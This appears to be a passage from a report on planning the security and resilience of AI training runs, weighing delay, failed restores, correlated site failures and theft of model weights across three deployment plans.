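The result depends on how the model weighs different losses. A missed deadline adds as much to the total as postponing one procedure by a day. The large network had 520 missed deadlines and about 859,000 procedure-days of delay, so the model was almost entirely minimising delay. Changing the relative weights by up to nine to one made little difference in the small network, but counting a missed deadline as a thousand times as bad as a day's delay might produce a different plan. Valuing a theft at 300 days involves the same kind of judgement.

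Helfrich and Grass also had to generate the hospitals' IT networks from public information, and the model leaves out failures that spread from one system to the next. Any change in either side's budget also requires a new calculation, as *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (2025) points out for power grids. Helfrich and Grass tried 20 pairs of budgets on the small network. Running the same 20 pairs for all 62 hospitals, at five days per pair, would take 100 days on the same computer.

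Most published work on such games is about systems other than AI training runs. *A review of attacker-defender games* (Hunt and Zhuang, 2024) covers 127 journal articles from 15 years. A developer would have to build its own model of a training run, but a table like the first one is probably enough to compare a handful of plans.

### What a reviewer should check

**Correlated risks.** A reviewer should ask what the sites have in common, such as administrators, software updates, a power company or a country at war, and recalculate the plan with one event disabling them all. Different kinds of loss can be linked too. If corruption and theft were independent, both would happen in 0.1% of runs under plan B. If every thief also corrupted the model, both would happen in 2% of runs, 20 times as often, though the average loss would stay the same.

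**Tested restores.** Plan C's 15-day delay assumes that three sites can resume from a checkpoint made on four. If nobody has tested this for a year, there may be a 37% chance that it doesn't work, as in the earlier restore drill example. Suppose a failed restore would force the run to start again on three sites. If that happened halfway through, the run would finish 83 days late. With a 37% chance of failure, C's average disruption loss would be 8.0 days, which is worse than A's. Monthly tests would reduce it to 4.4 days.

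To account for theft, the plan should count every site where the weights are readable, including any spare site that would take over after an attack. The reviewer should also ask for the break-even value, because a developer who can't say whether a theft is worth 200 days or 300 may still be sure that it is worth more than 48.

Plan A has a 2% chance of a 150-day delay, and plan B has a 4% chance. Under plan C, all four sites would be lost in about one run in 400,000 if they fail independently, but in one run in 25 if a single event can destroy them all. Even with independent sites, C has the highest chance of either a 150-day delay or a theft, at about 8%, compared with about 6% for B and 3% for A.
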